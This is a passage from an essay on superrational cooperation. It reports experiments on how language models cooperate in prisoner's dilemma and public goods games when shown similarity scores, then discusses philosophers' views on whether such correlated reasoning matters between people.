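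The models also responded to the payoffs as b > c/Δ implies. When the experimenters raised the benefit and kept the cost fixed, Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma already cooperated almost always at similarities of 10% to 30%. But the models cooperated much less readily in a three-player game, although they should have done so at about the same similarity scores as before. In that game, each player could pay 1 into a pool, and everyone, including the payer, got back half of it. A contribution therefore costs the payer 0.5 overall and brings each of the two others 0.5, so mΔb > c again requires a Δ above 1/2.

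Another model, acting as a judge, rated concern for the agent's own payoff as important throughout the models' written reasoning and concern for the total as mostly absent. It identified superrational arguments more often as similarity increased, in up to 96% of cases. A model's written reasoning may not be what produced its choice, but here the choices fit the reasoning fairly well. Favouritism towards one's own kind explains the choices less well. Za, Panos and Čuhel (2026), in *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, analysed over 200,000 decisions by seven models and found that the models cooperate as much with a correlated stranger as with a correlated copy.

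These results don't show that the models judge correlation well. Kundu and colleagues told some of them that the similarity score came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls. Only DeepSeek and Gemma recognised these scores as noise, and even they cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time when the score reached 100%. People can be just as credulous. In one study the paper cites, they were more helpful to strangers who shared their birthday. A meaningless score could still be some evidence of correlation if both agents see it and both are known to be swayed by it. But an agent that cooperates because of the score gets nothing against GPT 5.4 mini, which defects at every score.

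Scores based on real behaviour had a similar weakness. Kundu and colleagues had five models answer standard sets of test questions, calculated how similar each pair was, and showed them that score when they played. The average payoff in this game is 1 plus the share of choices that are cooperative, so the cooperation rates can be calculated from the published payoffs. With scores based on agreement about moral dilemmas, the models cooperated about 73% of the time. With scores based on a very hard exam, on which their answers often differed, they cooperated 2% of the time. But when the same models played the same game after judging their similarity themselves, by reading each other's answers and explanations on the same exam, they cooperated 62% of the time.

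How often two copies match is also a poor guide here. Two copies of GPT 5.4 mini match in every game because both always defect, so there is no variation from which to estimate Δ. At 80% similarity, two copies of Claude Haiku 4.5 each cooperate 70% of the time, but their answers vary independently, so they should match only 58% of the time despite having the same program and instructions. An observer who knew the 70% rate would learn nothing about one copy from the other's choice, but a copy that was still deliberating and didn't know its own tendencies could learn a good deal.

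These were mostly inexpensive models. Stronger ones may be more sceptical of the scores, but they may also be more likely to accept the argument. Kundu and colleagues cite Anthropic's evaluations of Claude Opus 4.7, in which more capable models had attitudes more favourable to EDT, a trend that Oesterheld and others had reported in 2025. The experiments don't provide the correlation ratio, however. The experimenters varied how similar the agents' reasoning was said to be, and every agent's goal was to earn points for itself.

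### Between people on Earth

None of the human experiments shows a Δ close to the 1/3 that would justify giving up something to benefit a stranger three times as much. Oesterheld thinks superrationality seldom matters between people on Earth, and Arif Ahmed holds a similar view. Oesterheld's main reason, apart from the small number of people, is that people usually deal with each other repeatedly and can see and respond to what the other does. The strategies that succeed in repeated games tend not to defect first, so sensible people can cooperate a great deal without appealing to correlation.

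Oesterheld also argues from evolution. Parents produce rough copies of themselves through both genes and upbringing, and our ancestors often faced situations like the prisoner's dilemma. Creatures who cooperated with those who decided as they did, and defected against everyone else, would have done well. Since most people don't seem to reason superrationally, he infers that the advantage can't have been large. But he also points out that evolution had a simpler solution, which was to make animals favour those who resemble them, and this weakens the inference. If that instinct produced the cooperation, the lack of superrational reasoning suggests that people had little need to reason about correlations, but it doesn't show that the correlations were unimportant.

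Gary Drescher takes the opposite view in *Good and Real* (2006). He thinks people already take such correlations into account, without having a theory of them, and that even an egoist therefore has reason to behave altruistically. Leslie similarly saw the beginnings of evidentialist reasoning in what motivates people to vote. Drescher adds that people who can't explain why they cooperate are easily talked out of it by arguments that seem sound. This would explain Nagel, who wanted to cooperate but gave up because he couldn't justify it, and the many philosophers who defect after long study. But Drescher's view is difficult to test, since both cooperating and being argued out of cooperating count in its favour.

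Oesterheld leans towards thinking that people have no strong intuitions of this sort in daily life. If Drescher is right, an ordinary cooperator's decision is correlated with more people's, since many share her unspoken reason. That isn't true of someone who cooperates only because she has worked through the decision theory.
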